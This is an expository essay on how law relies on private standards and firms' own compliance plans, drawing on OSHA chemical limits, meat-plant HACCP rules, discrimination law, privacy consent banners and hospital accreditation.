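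OSHA set the new legal limit in *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017). It estimated that the rule would eventually prevent 90 deaths and 46 new cases of chronic beryllium disease a year. If that is roughly right, finishing the work ten years sooner would have saved several hundred lives. OSHA found that the risk at 0.2 was still significant, but it could not show that employers could meet a lower limit. The remaining gap between the legal and voluntary limits therefore comes from the Act's feasibility test, and a faster procedure would not have closed it.

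### Flaws in the private list

Critics doubted that the voluntary list deserved regulators' trust. In 1988 Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem accused the hygienists' committee of depending on the companies whose products it judged. According to Robinson and colleagues, Castleman and Ziem found that 104 of the limits rested only on unpublished claims, often from scientists whose employers had a financial interest in the substance. Dow Chemical representatives, serving as consultants to the committee, influenced three limits. DuPont representatives were largely responsible for two others, including a limit for the plastics ingredient MOCA that was 73 times as high as NIOSH's recommendation.

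*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) re-examined the human studies that the association itself cited. Of roughly 2,700 people in those studies who had breathed concentrations at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered ill effects, including 93 of 372 beryllium workers. For the 1986 limits, the figure was 14%. Many of the groups contained only ten or so people, and researchers tend to study places where someone has already fallen ill, so the rate across industry was probably lower. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the promise that nearly all workers would be safe.

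Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits closely matched the concentrations measured in the studies but only poorly matched the harm. They concluded that the committee had, in effect, set many limits at levels industry could already achieve. If so, the annual revisions partly reflected improvements in ventilation and equipment, and the 1971 legal limits preserve what was practical in the 1960s.

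By relying on the list, OSHA also accepted its omissions. In 1989 it left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommended limits, because the hygienists had not evaluated them. NIOSH warned that 98 of the limits in the rule were too weak. Where NIOSH had its own numerical limit, OSHA's was typically two and a half times as high.

Even so, adopting the list in 1971 was not a mistake, because the realistic alternative for most of the 425 substances was no federal limit. The more serious error was adopting it without a workable way to revise it.

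### Whether copied standards always freeze

Many legal scholars argue that courts and procedural requirements have made American rule-making in general slow and rigid. The GAO figures give this limited support. OSHA standards finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so the process did not slow steadily. But OSHA finished only 10 standards in the 2000s, down from 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s.

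Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the argument on a different agency in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They studied rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990 and found only weak and mixed evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. The department manages public land and wildlife, and few of its rules require the kind of proof that the benzene decision demands. Their result suggests that ossification depends on what an agency has to prove and does not inevitably follow from putting a standard into law.

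The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a new edition of its boiler and pressure vessel code every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes particular editions binding on nuclear plants, and every few years it issues a rule that adds newer ones. It invites public comment first, and attaches conditions where its own engineers disagree with the code. The law therefore runs a few years behind the private standard, while OSHA's rules can run several decades behind. Those rules draw on about 200 consensus standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them. The Commission has an easier task than OSHA because it deals with a single industry, its staff sit on the committees that write the code, and it need not prove that each amendment removes a significant risk.

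### Dated references and references "as amended"

A law could avoid the lag by citing a private standard "as amended", which would make each new edition binding automatically. Lawyers call this a dynamic reference, and a citation of one dated edition a static reference. Federal agencies have used both for the hygienists' list. *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor*, from FACOSH, an advisory council on the safety of federal employees, gives examples. The Department of Energy required its contractors to follow the 2005 edition wherever it was stricter than OSHA's limits. The State Department applied the hygienists' limit whenever it was lower than the legal one, without naming an edition.

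If laws had used dynamic references to this list, its updates would nearly always have tightened the rules. By the council's count, the hygienists lowered more than 200 limits between 1968 and 2011 and raised only about six.

The legal objection is that a private committee would be changing the law. The State Department may tie its own workplaces to another organization's list, as any employer could. If a statute did the same to private companies, an unelected committee could expose them to new penalties without a vote or a public hearing. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Federal regulations on incorporation by reference avoid the problem by limiting each citation to the approved edition and excluding later ones.

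The objection is particularly strong for the hygienists' list. According to Howard, the association does not try to balance competing interests on its committees or to work in the open. It also sells the list under copyright, so employers would have to pay to read the law that bound them. Chemical companies influenced the committee when its figures were only advice, and they would have far more reason to do so if its decisions took effect as law.

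Several experts told GAO they favoured a compromise in which Congress would let OSHA update outdated limits in groups, using industry consensus standards as evidence. OSHA would still have to issue each update itself, which answers the objection about private lawmaking, but would no longer have to analyse every hazard separately. A House subcommittee held hearings on updating the limits in 2002, but Congress left the procedure unchanged.

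## When the law makes firms write and follow their own safety plans

OSHA's chemical limits stayed fixed largely because the agency had to justify each number for every industry that used the substance. Management-based regulation avoids that burden, because each firm writes its own rules and can revise them whenever its equipment or knowledge changes. But the regulator then has to judge thousands of different plans instead of enforcing one standard.

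### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that the government compel each large company to write rules suited to its own operations. A public agency would hear from citizens' groups and then approve the rules or send them back, rejecting any that fell below the legislature's minimum standards. The company would pay for its own compliance staff. If managers overruled those staff, the head of compliance would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. Breaking an approved company rule would be an offence. Government inspectors would mainly audit the compliance staff, though they would still inspect small firms directly.

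Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 executives, and much of his evidence came from the drug industry. At the Australian subsidiary of one American company, three inspectors from head office arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors could also use methods that public officials could not. One manager, for example, slipped understrength samples into the laboratory to find out whether the analysts would report them.

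Rules written for one firm can also settle disputes that general rules cannot. In some Australian meat-packing plants, health officials wanted workers to wash the floors often, while safety officials wanted dry floors because the workers carried knives. Under Braithwaite's scheme, each plant would propose its own solution, and the agencies could accept it without setting a precedent for the others.

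Braithwaite conceded that companies would write rules that helped them evade the law, and that their lawyers would study the wording more closely than any official would. Braithwaite's only reply was that long general rules have loopholes too. Approval can also become routine. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most mining companies' plans for roof support, dust and ventilation with about two days' work. About 90% of the dust plans were simply the agency's own questionnaire, filled in. Braithwaite offered this as evidence that approval need not take much work, but it also suggests that few of those companies had written their own rules. Many later laws of this type, including California's SB 53, do not require prior approval.

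### When plans make more sense than limits

Legislators can usually regulate more simply by dictating a method, such as a particular chimney filter, or setting a measurable target, such as an emissions limit. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that dictated methods work when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and that targets work when the regulator can measure results cheaply. The case for making firms write their own plans is strongest when neither condition holds.

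Food contamination is a good example. Inspectors cannot see bacteria, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. Contamination also varies within a single batch, so a few clean samples prove little. The plants the US Department of Agriculture regulates make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza, and no single method would suit them all.

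Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show which duties the law needs to impose. Suppose a factory expects that a study of its chemical use has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save $1 million, and otherwise will reveal nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 to the factory. The factory will do it without any law if it costs $60,000, but not if it costs $150,000, even though one such factory in ten would find a saving that might also cut pollution. In the second case the law only needs to require the study, because a factory that finds the saving will make the change for its own benefit.

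A law that leaves planning voluntary but forces firms to carry out whatever they plan can discourage them from planning. Suppose a factory expects to gain $100,000 from a study, but the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that would help the public and cost the factory $2 million. If the regulator would insist on that measure, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so the factory does better not to do the study.

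Food safety generally requires the law to make firms both write safety plans and follow them. Investigators can seldom trace an illness to one processing plant, so a careless plant pays for little of the harm it causes and has too little reason to study its hazards or fix them.

To enforce the duties to write a safety plan and follow it, a regulator needs access to the data behind each plan, staff who can tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm follows it. Otherwise, a firm can write a weak plan if inspectors cannot judge the analysis, or ignore a good one if they cannot observe the work. How often inspectors need to visit depends on the hazard. One visit can confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration, but workers may clean surfaces properly only while an inspector is in the building.

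The wording of the duty also affects enforcement. Massachusetts asks factories that use toxic chemicals for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a firm's operating instructions must cover, from start-up to emergency shutdown. Vague wording gives inspectors little to enforce, but very detailed wording removes the flexibility that plans were meant to give firms.

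### Meat plants after 1996

The best-known planning method, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), began as a voluntary one. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and US Army laboratories to make food safe enough for astronauts. Testing the finished product could not give enough assurance, partly because testing destroys the food sampled. The developers instead looked for each production step where contamination could occur and controlled it there. Other food companies also adopted the method.

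Federal meat inspection still relied on sight, touch and smell, a method inspectors and critics called "poke and sniff". In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from a restaurant chain infected more than 700 people in the western United States with a strain of E. coli, and four children died. Inspectors could not have seen or smelled the bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants.

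Under the rule, a plant first draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It then picks the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. A maker of cooked sausages might choose the oven and set a minimum temperature for the centre of the meat. The plan must state who checks each limit and how often, and what the plant will do when a batch misses it, including how it will keep that batch off the market. The plant keeps records of all this for government inspectors. It does not need approval before it starts, but it breaks the rule if its plan turns out to be inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

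The department also set limits for Salmonella and E. coli and took samples to check them. The sampling was too sparse to be the main safeguard, but it could show the department when a plant's plan looked sound on paper and did not work.

The Salmonella limits lost much of their force in a lawsuit. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef grinder, repeatedly failed the tests, and the department moved to withdraw its inspectors. This would have closed the plant, which could not legally sell meat without them. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the limits exceeded the department's powers because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. The department could keep testing, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing. Companies still had to write and follow safety plans, but a grinder with a clean plant and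 a good plan could now satisfy the department while selling beef that had arrived contaminated.

### What happened to contamination and illness

The early figures were encouraging. In the department's own sampling, Salmonella was 10% to 60% less common than before the rule, depending on the product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that infections from seven major foodborne bacteria fell 23% between 1996 and 2001.

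Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons don't account for other changes in the same years. The illness figures are the weaker evidence, because people catch the same bacteria from eggs, vegetables and other foods that the meat rule did not cover. The sampling figures relate directly to the regulated plants, but nearly all American meat plants came under the rule within a few years, which left no similar unregulated group for comparison. The plans and the Salmonella limits also took effect together, so it is unclear which of them caused the fall.

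The plans were often poor. In 2000 and 2001 the department examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not finished its hazard analysis. Those 47 were less than 1% of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest. GAO reported in 2002 that the department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

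Contamination fell while many plants were working from incomplete analyses. Simpler parts of the rule, such as written limits, regular checks and the prospect of failing a government test, may explain much of the drop.

Fish processors were supervised less closely. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, imposed HACCP on them too but could visit each one only about once a year. An inspector normally examined a single product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector just read documents. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it, though their sanitary practices had improved. Canada's regulator was better funded and could afford to require fish processors to get their plans approved in advance.

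A firm also has reason to leave some hazards out of its plan, especially those that only it knows about and that would be expensive to fix. Critics of HACCP argued that firms had a similar reason to falsify records, since an honest entry could bring a penalty and few employees had legal protection if they exposed a false one.

In 2024 the department tried to restore a binding measure by proposing to ban the sale of raw chicken and turkey products that carried more than a set amount of the Salmonella strains most likely to make people ill. Critics disputed the department's legal authority and the cost to small producers, and the department withdrew the proposal in April 2025. Poultry plants must still plan for Salmonella, but for most raw poultry a failed test does not by itself stop a sale.

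### Toxic-waste planning in the states

Massachusetts requires less of its factories than the meat rule requires of slaughterhouses. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, a factory that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how they move through the plant, evaluate ways to use less in a plan, and report to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan. But the factory does not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it because the law treats it as a trade secret.

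The theory is that factories required to look for ways to save money will adopt the ones they find. In a 1997 evaluation, about 80% of the factories surveyed reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Massachusetts partly credits the law for a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in emissions. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable programme also did better than the national average, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

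*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s, and factories in every state reported to the same federal Toxic Release Inventory. Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to have changed their operations to create less waste.

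Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear's research found an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants elsewhere. That figure doesn't account for toxicity, and the plants supplied the numbers themselves. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for meat, because the comparison plants faced the same national economy and federal laws but had no planning duty.

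Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, used the same register to study a wider set of state programmes, which included technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes cut a typical factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. Because they included only factories that reported every year, the result may not hold for those that opened, closed or fell below the reporting threshold.

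### Which parts did the work

The Massachusetts law and others like it rarely force a firm to act on what its analysis finds, so they are a fairly clean test of whether analysis alone can change behaviour. The evidence suggests that it can. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking for savings costs money, and managers who expect only a modest return will spend the time on something else unless the law requires them to look.

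Public disclosure alone cannot explain Bennear's result, because federal law required factories in every state to publish their releases. It may still have helped, since a manager who has to publish a factory's releases has more reason to use a plan that would lower them.

Bui and Kapon found that technical advice reduced releases only of substances that the government did not already regulate through fixed technical standards, probably because factories had already made most of the cheap cuts in releases of the regulated ones. They also found that filing fees and penalties reduced releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that firms respond to pressure mainly where outsiders can check the result.

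The effect of planning probably weakens over time. Suppose a factory's first plan identifies a $5,000 lid for a solvent tank that would pay for itself within a year, and a sealed production line that would prevent far more pollution but cost $5 million and never pay for itself. The factory buys only the lid. When it plans again a few years later, the sealed line is the only option left, and the factory declines it again. Many participants in the conference on which Coglianese and Nash based their article thought that the biggest environmental improvements require such large investments, and doubted that planning alone could produce them. A survey of 3,200 factories, also presented there, fits that view. Firms that adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted reported better recycling and energy use and fewer spills, but no clear gains on other measures.

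Some effects may instead grow with time. What a firm learns from its analysis may reach its designers only when it next develops a product or rebuilds a production line, which can take years. Bui and Kapon found that the programmes' benefits also spread to factories in other states, mainly through industry contacts and much less through geographical closeness. A researcher who compares states with and without a law could therefore see the gap narrow because plants outside were catching up, even if plants under the law were still improving.

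An enforceable outside measure of safety gives firms a reason to go beyond low-cost changes, but legislators turn to plans mostly where good measures are hard to find. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* concluded that systematic research is lacking on which type of rule works best under which conditions, and advised regulators to choose a design they are able to enforce. The meat rule suggests that plans and outside measures can work together. Its Salmonella tests were too slow and too few to replace the plans, but they could identify plants whose plans were failing without requiring an inspector to understand the plan.

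## How compliance becomes paperwork

A meat inspector can swab a carcass to learn whether a plant's safety plan is working, but a judge in a discrimination case has no such test. The dispute is usually about why a manager passed someone over, and managers seldom admit to an unlawful motive. Judges therefore rely on indirect evidence, much of it paperwork that the employer produced. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how that paperwork came to count as proof of compliance.

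### From a vague law to an accepted form

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred American employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin, but it did not define discrimination or require any particular office or procedure. Employers had to guess what would satisfy the courts, so they created equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and multi-stage disciplinary systems to show they were paying attention to the law. Some employers gave their equal-opportunity officers no authority over hiring or promotion.

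Personnel managers and employment lawyers then spread these forms from company to company. Lawyers reassured clients that the right procedures would protect them from lawsuits. Managers also changed what the procedures were for. Some diversity programmes came to cover differences in dress style as well as race, and treated racism as a clash of personalities.

Once most large employers had similar procedures, their lawyers could present these procedures in court as evidence that an employer was fair. Most federal judges had previously run organisations or represented large ones, so they were used to thinking this way. When judges ruled for employers, other employers learned that having the procedures was enough. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law requires. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019),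 a review of Edelman's book on the theory, the resulting practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to reduce it.

Judges gave employers' own policies legal force case by case, absorbing them into the law without a decision by Congress. A firm that writes its own rules under a vague statute also gets the first chance to interpret them, which is one issue in the dispute over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework.

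### What federal judges accepted

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last part of the theory on federal employment rulings from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth ruling from a database of about 51,000, for a sample of 1,024. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge in each case treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure.

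The researchers counted a ruling as deferential if the judge treated the existence of a procedure as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In one New York case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer, Baccarat, had a complaints procedure, but it required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged both flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for Baccarat.

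In the district courts, where cases begin, 20% to 30% of rulings were deferential in the 1970s and 1980s, and more than 35% were by 1999. The researchers found no deferential rulings in the appeals courts before 1980, but the share there reached almost 30% by the mid-1990s. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers did not count a ruling as deferential if the judge had examined the procedure even briefly. Judges deferred most often when they had to infer an employer's intent.

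A later analysis of the same rulings, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), found that each procedure a judge accepted on trust cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, enough to turn an even chance into about one in four. Employees did almost as badly when the judge accepted a procedure on trust as when the judge examined it and found it adequate. Judges accepted almost twice as many procedures on trust as they examined and approved.

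A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies only to strengthen the opinion. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole pattern. Deference made the most difference among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more than conservative judges did. Deference was also just as strongly linked to the outcome in 450 rulings on employers' requests to decide a case without a trial, where judges must draw every reasonable inference in the employee's favour. These results make deliberate pretext unlikely, but some employers with formal procedures may simply have had stronger cases. The sample also leaves out employees who never sued because a lawyer told them the employer's procedures would defeat them.

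### Which employer programmes changed anything

Judges who accept a procedure on trust assume that such procedures generally work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested that assumption for seven common programmes at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. The study combined a survey of when each workplace adopted each programme with the annual reports on staff race and sex that American employers above a certain size must file with the federal government. It then compared each workplace before and after adoption, allowing for trends that affected all employers and for changes in the workplace's size, workforce and local labour market.

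The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. For a small group, a change in the odds is nearly the same as a change in its share. At workplaces that set up a diversity committee, for example, Black women's estimated share of management jobs rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
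| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

The three programmes at the top of the table all make a specific person or group responsible for results. Kalev and colleagues explain these programmes' success with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organisation pursues a new goal only when it gives the job to a specialist with authority. Line managers already have production targets and budgets to meet, so a goal that everyone shares tends to come last. An affirmative action officer compares the workforce with the local labour market every year, sets targets and tells departments when they fall behind.

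Diversity training tries to change what individual managers believe without changing how they hire and promote. It can also provoke resentment, as laboratory studies and surveys had already suggested. For white women, its effect was significantly more favourable at workplaces that had also assigned responsibility for diversity.

Outside scrutiny mattered too. Federal contractors had to take affirmative action, but winning a contract did not by itself bring more women or Black people into management. The odds of being in management rose about 8% for white women and for Black men after a federal compliance review, and they rose for white women, Black women and Black men after a discrimination lawsuit. Training was followed by gains for white women and Black men at federal contractors, and by losses for white and Black women at other companies.

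These results don't show who reached senior jobs, because the federal reports put every manager above first-line supervisor in one category. Employers also chose which programmes to adopt, and a new chief executive who cared about diversity might have both appointed a committee and promoted more women. Kalev and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the workplaces that eventually adopted each programme.

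The findings complicate Edelman's theory. It counts equal-opportunity offices among the structures that can be merely symbolic, yet employing full-time diversity staff was one of the most effective programmes in the study. An office can therefore be effective or symbolic, depending on its staff's authority and targets. A court that accepts any of these programmes as proof of compliance gives an employer as much credit for an annual training day as for a committee that changes who becomes a manager.

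### Privacy notices and consent banners

Privacy regulation is a second test, in an industry that at first governed itself. Starting in the 1990s, American websites posted privacy notices and paid private certifiers such as TRUSTe for seals to display. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it advertised.

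The legal scholar Ari Waldman calls this period of notices and self-regulation a first wave of privacy law. His paper *The New Privacy Law* describes a second wave, in which lawmakers give people rights over their data and rely on companies' internal compliance to protect them. Waldman counted eleven such proposals in Congress and forty in the states over three years. The EU had already taken this approach in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and began to apply in 2018. The regulation requires "appropriate" safeguards, written records, advance assessments of risky projects and, for some organisations, a data protection officer.

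Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that privacy law is following the same path as employment law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products, watched demonstrations of those products, and concluded that companies and regulators were mistaking weak training, audits and paper trails for privacy protection. But a critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) said it was false to conclude that privacy assessments don't work. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* thinks corporate privacy programmes are generally good, but accepts that they have significant shortcomings. Interviews can show that staff treat assessments as a formality, but not how much this harms customers.

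Consent banners are easier to measure because anyone can open a website and check them. EU law generally requires websites to get a visitor's consent before using tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used banners from the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of the sites required a clear action to consent, made refusing as easy as accepting, and left optional boxes unticked. A few suppliers had spread a standard form across the web, much as personnel managers had spread grievance procedures.

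Nouwens and colleagues then tested different designs in a small experiment with 40 volunteers. Taking the "reject" button off the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. A site with that design can show a regulator a long record of consent, though much of that consent depends on where the site put the button.

Even a well-designed cookie banner can offer a choice that the site ignores. In September 2025 the French data protection authority fined the online retailer Shein €150 million after finding that its site placed advertising cookies before visitors made any choice and kept placing new ones after they clicked "refuse all". Shein said it would appeal. Two months later the European Commission proposed requiring websites to let people refuse with a single click, which would replace part of a vague duty with a specific method.

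### Vague law with an active regulator

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with corporate privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain. They found the strongest practice in Germany and the United States, where privacy officers tended to have senior status and specialists worked inside the business units. American law was vaguer than German law. The Federal Trade Commission enforced a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and companies could not be sure what it would pursue next. Because the standard could rise, completing a fixed checklist was a poor defence. In France and Spain, companies concentrated more on filing what the regulator asked for.

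Whether vague wording leads to paper compliance depends on who interprets it and how often. Employers largely interpreted the Civil Rights Act themselves, and judges approved their interpretation years later. American privacy officers, by contrast, had to watch a regulator that kept bringing new cases.

The strength of this evidence depends on whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan relied heavily on privacy officers with good reputations, who are likely to know the best programmes and to think well of their own. Waldman also spoke to engineers, who design the products. Both accounts could be accurate, since a privacy officer may have the board's attention but little influence over an engineer with a deadline. The interviews can't show how common either situation is.

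### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Pollution inspections give a broader view than interviews. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when facilities that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of penalties. Inspections and threats affect firms differently. A manager who makes a promise to end a confrontation has less reason to keep it once the regulator leaves. A manager who volunteers has some other reason to act, and regular inspections reassure that manager that rivals are not saving money by cheating.

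This qualifies the finding of Maxwell and colleagues that political pressure leads firms to cut their toxic releases. Under pressure, a firm may make a promise, and even improve at first, without having a lasting reason to keep the promise. The platforms that cut back their commitments under the EU's disinformation code had also made them while a law was on its way.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This is awkward for lawmakers, who usually step in because some firms have behaved badly and may then ask those same firms to supervise themselves. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. Their evidence is observational, so part of the difference between volunteers and threatened firms may reflect which firms regulators choose to threaten.

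### How an outsider can tell

The amount of paperwork is a poor guide to whether compliance is more than symbolic. In the study by Kalev and colleagues, each additional formal personnel policy was associated with slightly lower odds that a manager was Black. Hours of training are a poor guide for the same reason. It is more useful to know whether a named person can change decisions and has to report progress against a target. If a compliance officer has no target to meet and no say over hiring, product design or release dates, an outsider has good reason to suspect that the post is symbolic.

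How a firm has applied its policy also matters, particularly when the policy conflicted with what the firm wanted to do. In one of the cases Krieger and colleagues describe, Mississippi Power & Light said that its rule against employing relatives had stopped it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court found that the company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. If a firm cites a rule only after a complaint, or the rule never stops the firm from doing what it wants, the rule was probably not governing its conduct. A procedure that routes complaints through the person accused, like Baccarat's, is suspect even before anyone uses it.

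Outsiders can test some of a firm's promises without its help. Nouwens and colleagues found that most cookie banners failed using only a browser, and the French authority could check whether cookies stopped when a visitor refused them. Such tests are most reliable when the firm doesn't expect them, because a firm that does may prepare for them, as some auditors did by altering their files before inspections. Outsiders who can read a firm's policy but can't test the result can judge only the policy.

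Outsiders who can't test the result of a firm's promise can still use the circumstances to help predict whether the firm will keep it. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that a firm is least likely to keep a promise if it has a poor record, made the promise under threat of penalties, and was rarely inspected afterward.

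## When the law accepts an industry's own certificate

Regular inspection helps keep firms to their promises, but a government may not have enough inspectors. It can instead grant "deemed status", which means treating firms that hold a private body's certificate as compliant. American law has done this for hospitals since 1965, and in 1975 it began to rely on credit ratings in much the same way. In both industries, the organisation that needs approval pays the private body that grants it.

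### How a surgeons' standard became a route to Medicare

In 1917 the American College of Surgeons wrote a one-page minimum standard for hospitals. It covered basics such as an organised medical staff, a record for every patient, and a laboratory. When the College first inspected larger hospitals, only 89 of 692 met the standard. Hospitals took part voluntarily, and the College could penalise those that failed only by leaving them off its approved list.

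The programme eventually became too expensive for the surgeons alone. In 1951 they joined with associations of physicians and hospitals to create what is now called the Joint Commission. It took over the inspections, so hospitals and doctors controlled the body that judged them.

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it needed a quick way to decide which hospitals to pay. According to GAO (1979), the statute named the Joint Commission, and the hospitals it accredited automatically met all but two of Medicare's requirements. Other hospitals had to pass an inspection by a state agency.

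Hospitals had sought the Commission's accreditation mainly for prestige, but the law also made it a way to qualify for Medicare payments. The Commission had begun charging for inspections only a year earlier. In 1986 it set up an affiliate that sold advice to hospitals. By 2003 more than 80% of hospitals qualified for Medicare through the Commission's certificate, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). The Commission's revenue in 2022 was about $209 million.

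These sources of income give an accreditor reasons to be lenient. A hospital that loses its certificate stops paying fees, and one that finds its accreditor too strict can move to a rival or choose state inspection. *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the conflicts. Accreditors' board members are often senior managers of hospitals that those accreditors inspect. CMS had also recently found two inspectors whose organisation was accrediting a facility that employed them. When CMS asked for public comments in 2018 on accreditors that also sell advice, several people replied that accreditors might overlook faults at hospitals that had bought their advice, to make it look effective, or exaggerate faults to make it seem more valuable.

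### What the re-inspections found

CMS used to test accreditors by sending state inspectors into a sample of hospitals soon after the accreditor had left. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examined 500 of these re-inspections from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, such as inadequate nursing or poor infection control, in 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of the 157, or 78%.

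The Commission's president replied, in American Medical News (2004), that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. Both that figure and the 78% figure are correct. The state inspectors checked 22 requirements at each of 500 hospitals, or about 11,000 in all. A hospital that meets 21 of the 22 scores 95%, but if the one it misses is infection control, its patients are still at risk. The 78% figure is the better measure of an inspector, whose job is to find the hospitals that fail.

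The Commission's stronger objection was about timing. A hospital can prepare for an announced inspection and then slip back, so the state inspectors may have found faults that were not there earlier. CMS staff tried to allow for this by counting a fault as missed only if it had probably existed during the first visit, and they let the Commission dispute their decisions. GAO also focused on the faults the Commission missed and gave it no credit for those it found and hospitals then fixed. The sample does not represent all accredited hospitals.

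CMS publishes a different figure, the disparity rate. It is the share of all re-inspections in which the state found at least one serious fault that the accreditor had missed. For GAO's sample it would be 123 out of 500, or about 25%. For hospitals in the 2019 fiscal year it was 42%, down from 47% a year earlier.

GAO warned that the disparity rate can be misleading. Suppose state inspectors visit 200 hospitals and find serious faults in 60, and the accreditor missed 45 of those. The disparity rate is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. Now suppose hospitals improve, so that only 20 have serious faults, but the accreditor misses all of them. The rate falls to 10% even though the accreditor is doing worse. The rise from about 25% to 42% is weak evidence that accreditors got worse, because state inspectors may have found more faults.

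Some missed faults also matter more than others. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes a small sample of psychiatric hospitals where the problems accreditors missed mostly involved records and notices, such as failing to tell patients in writing that no doctor was on site around the clock.

Accreditors rarely refuse a certificate. In the 2021 fiscal year, the Joint Commission carried out 913 hospital inspections and denied accreditation four times. DNV, a smaller rival, denied it 13 times in 167 inspections. The gap is partly because an accreditor must refuse a new applicant with a serious fault, and new applicants made up a quarter of DNV's inspections but only 4% of the Commission's. CMS also found that accreditors sometimes recorded serious faults as minor ones, which makes the number of denials artificially low.

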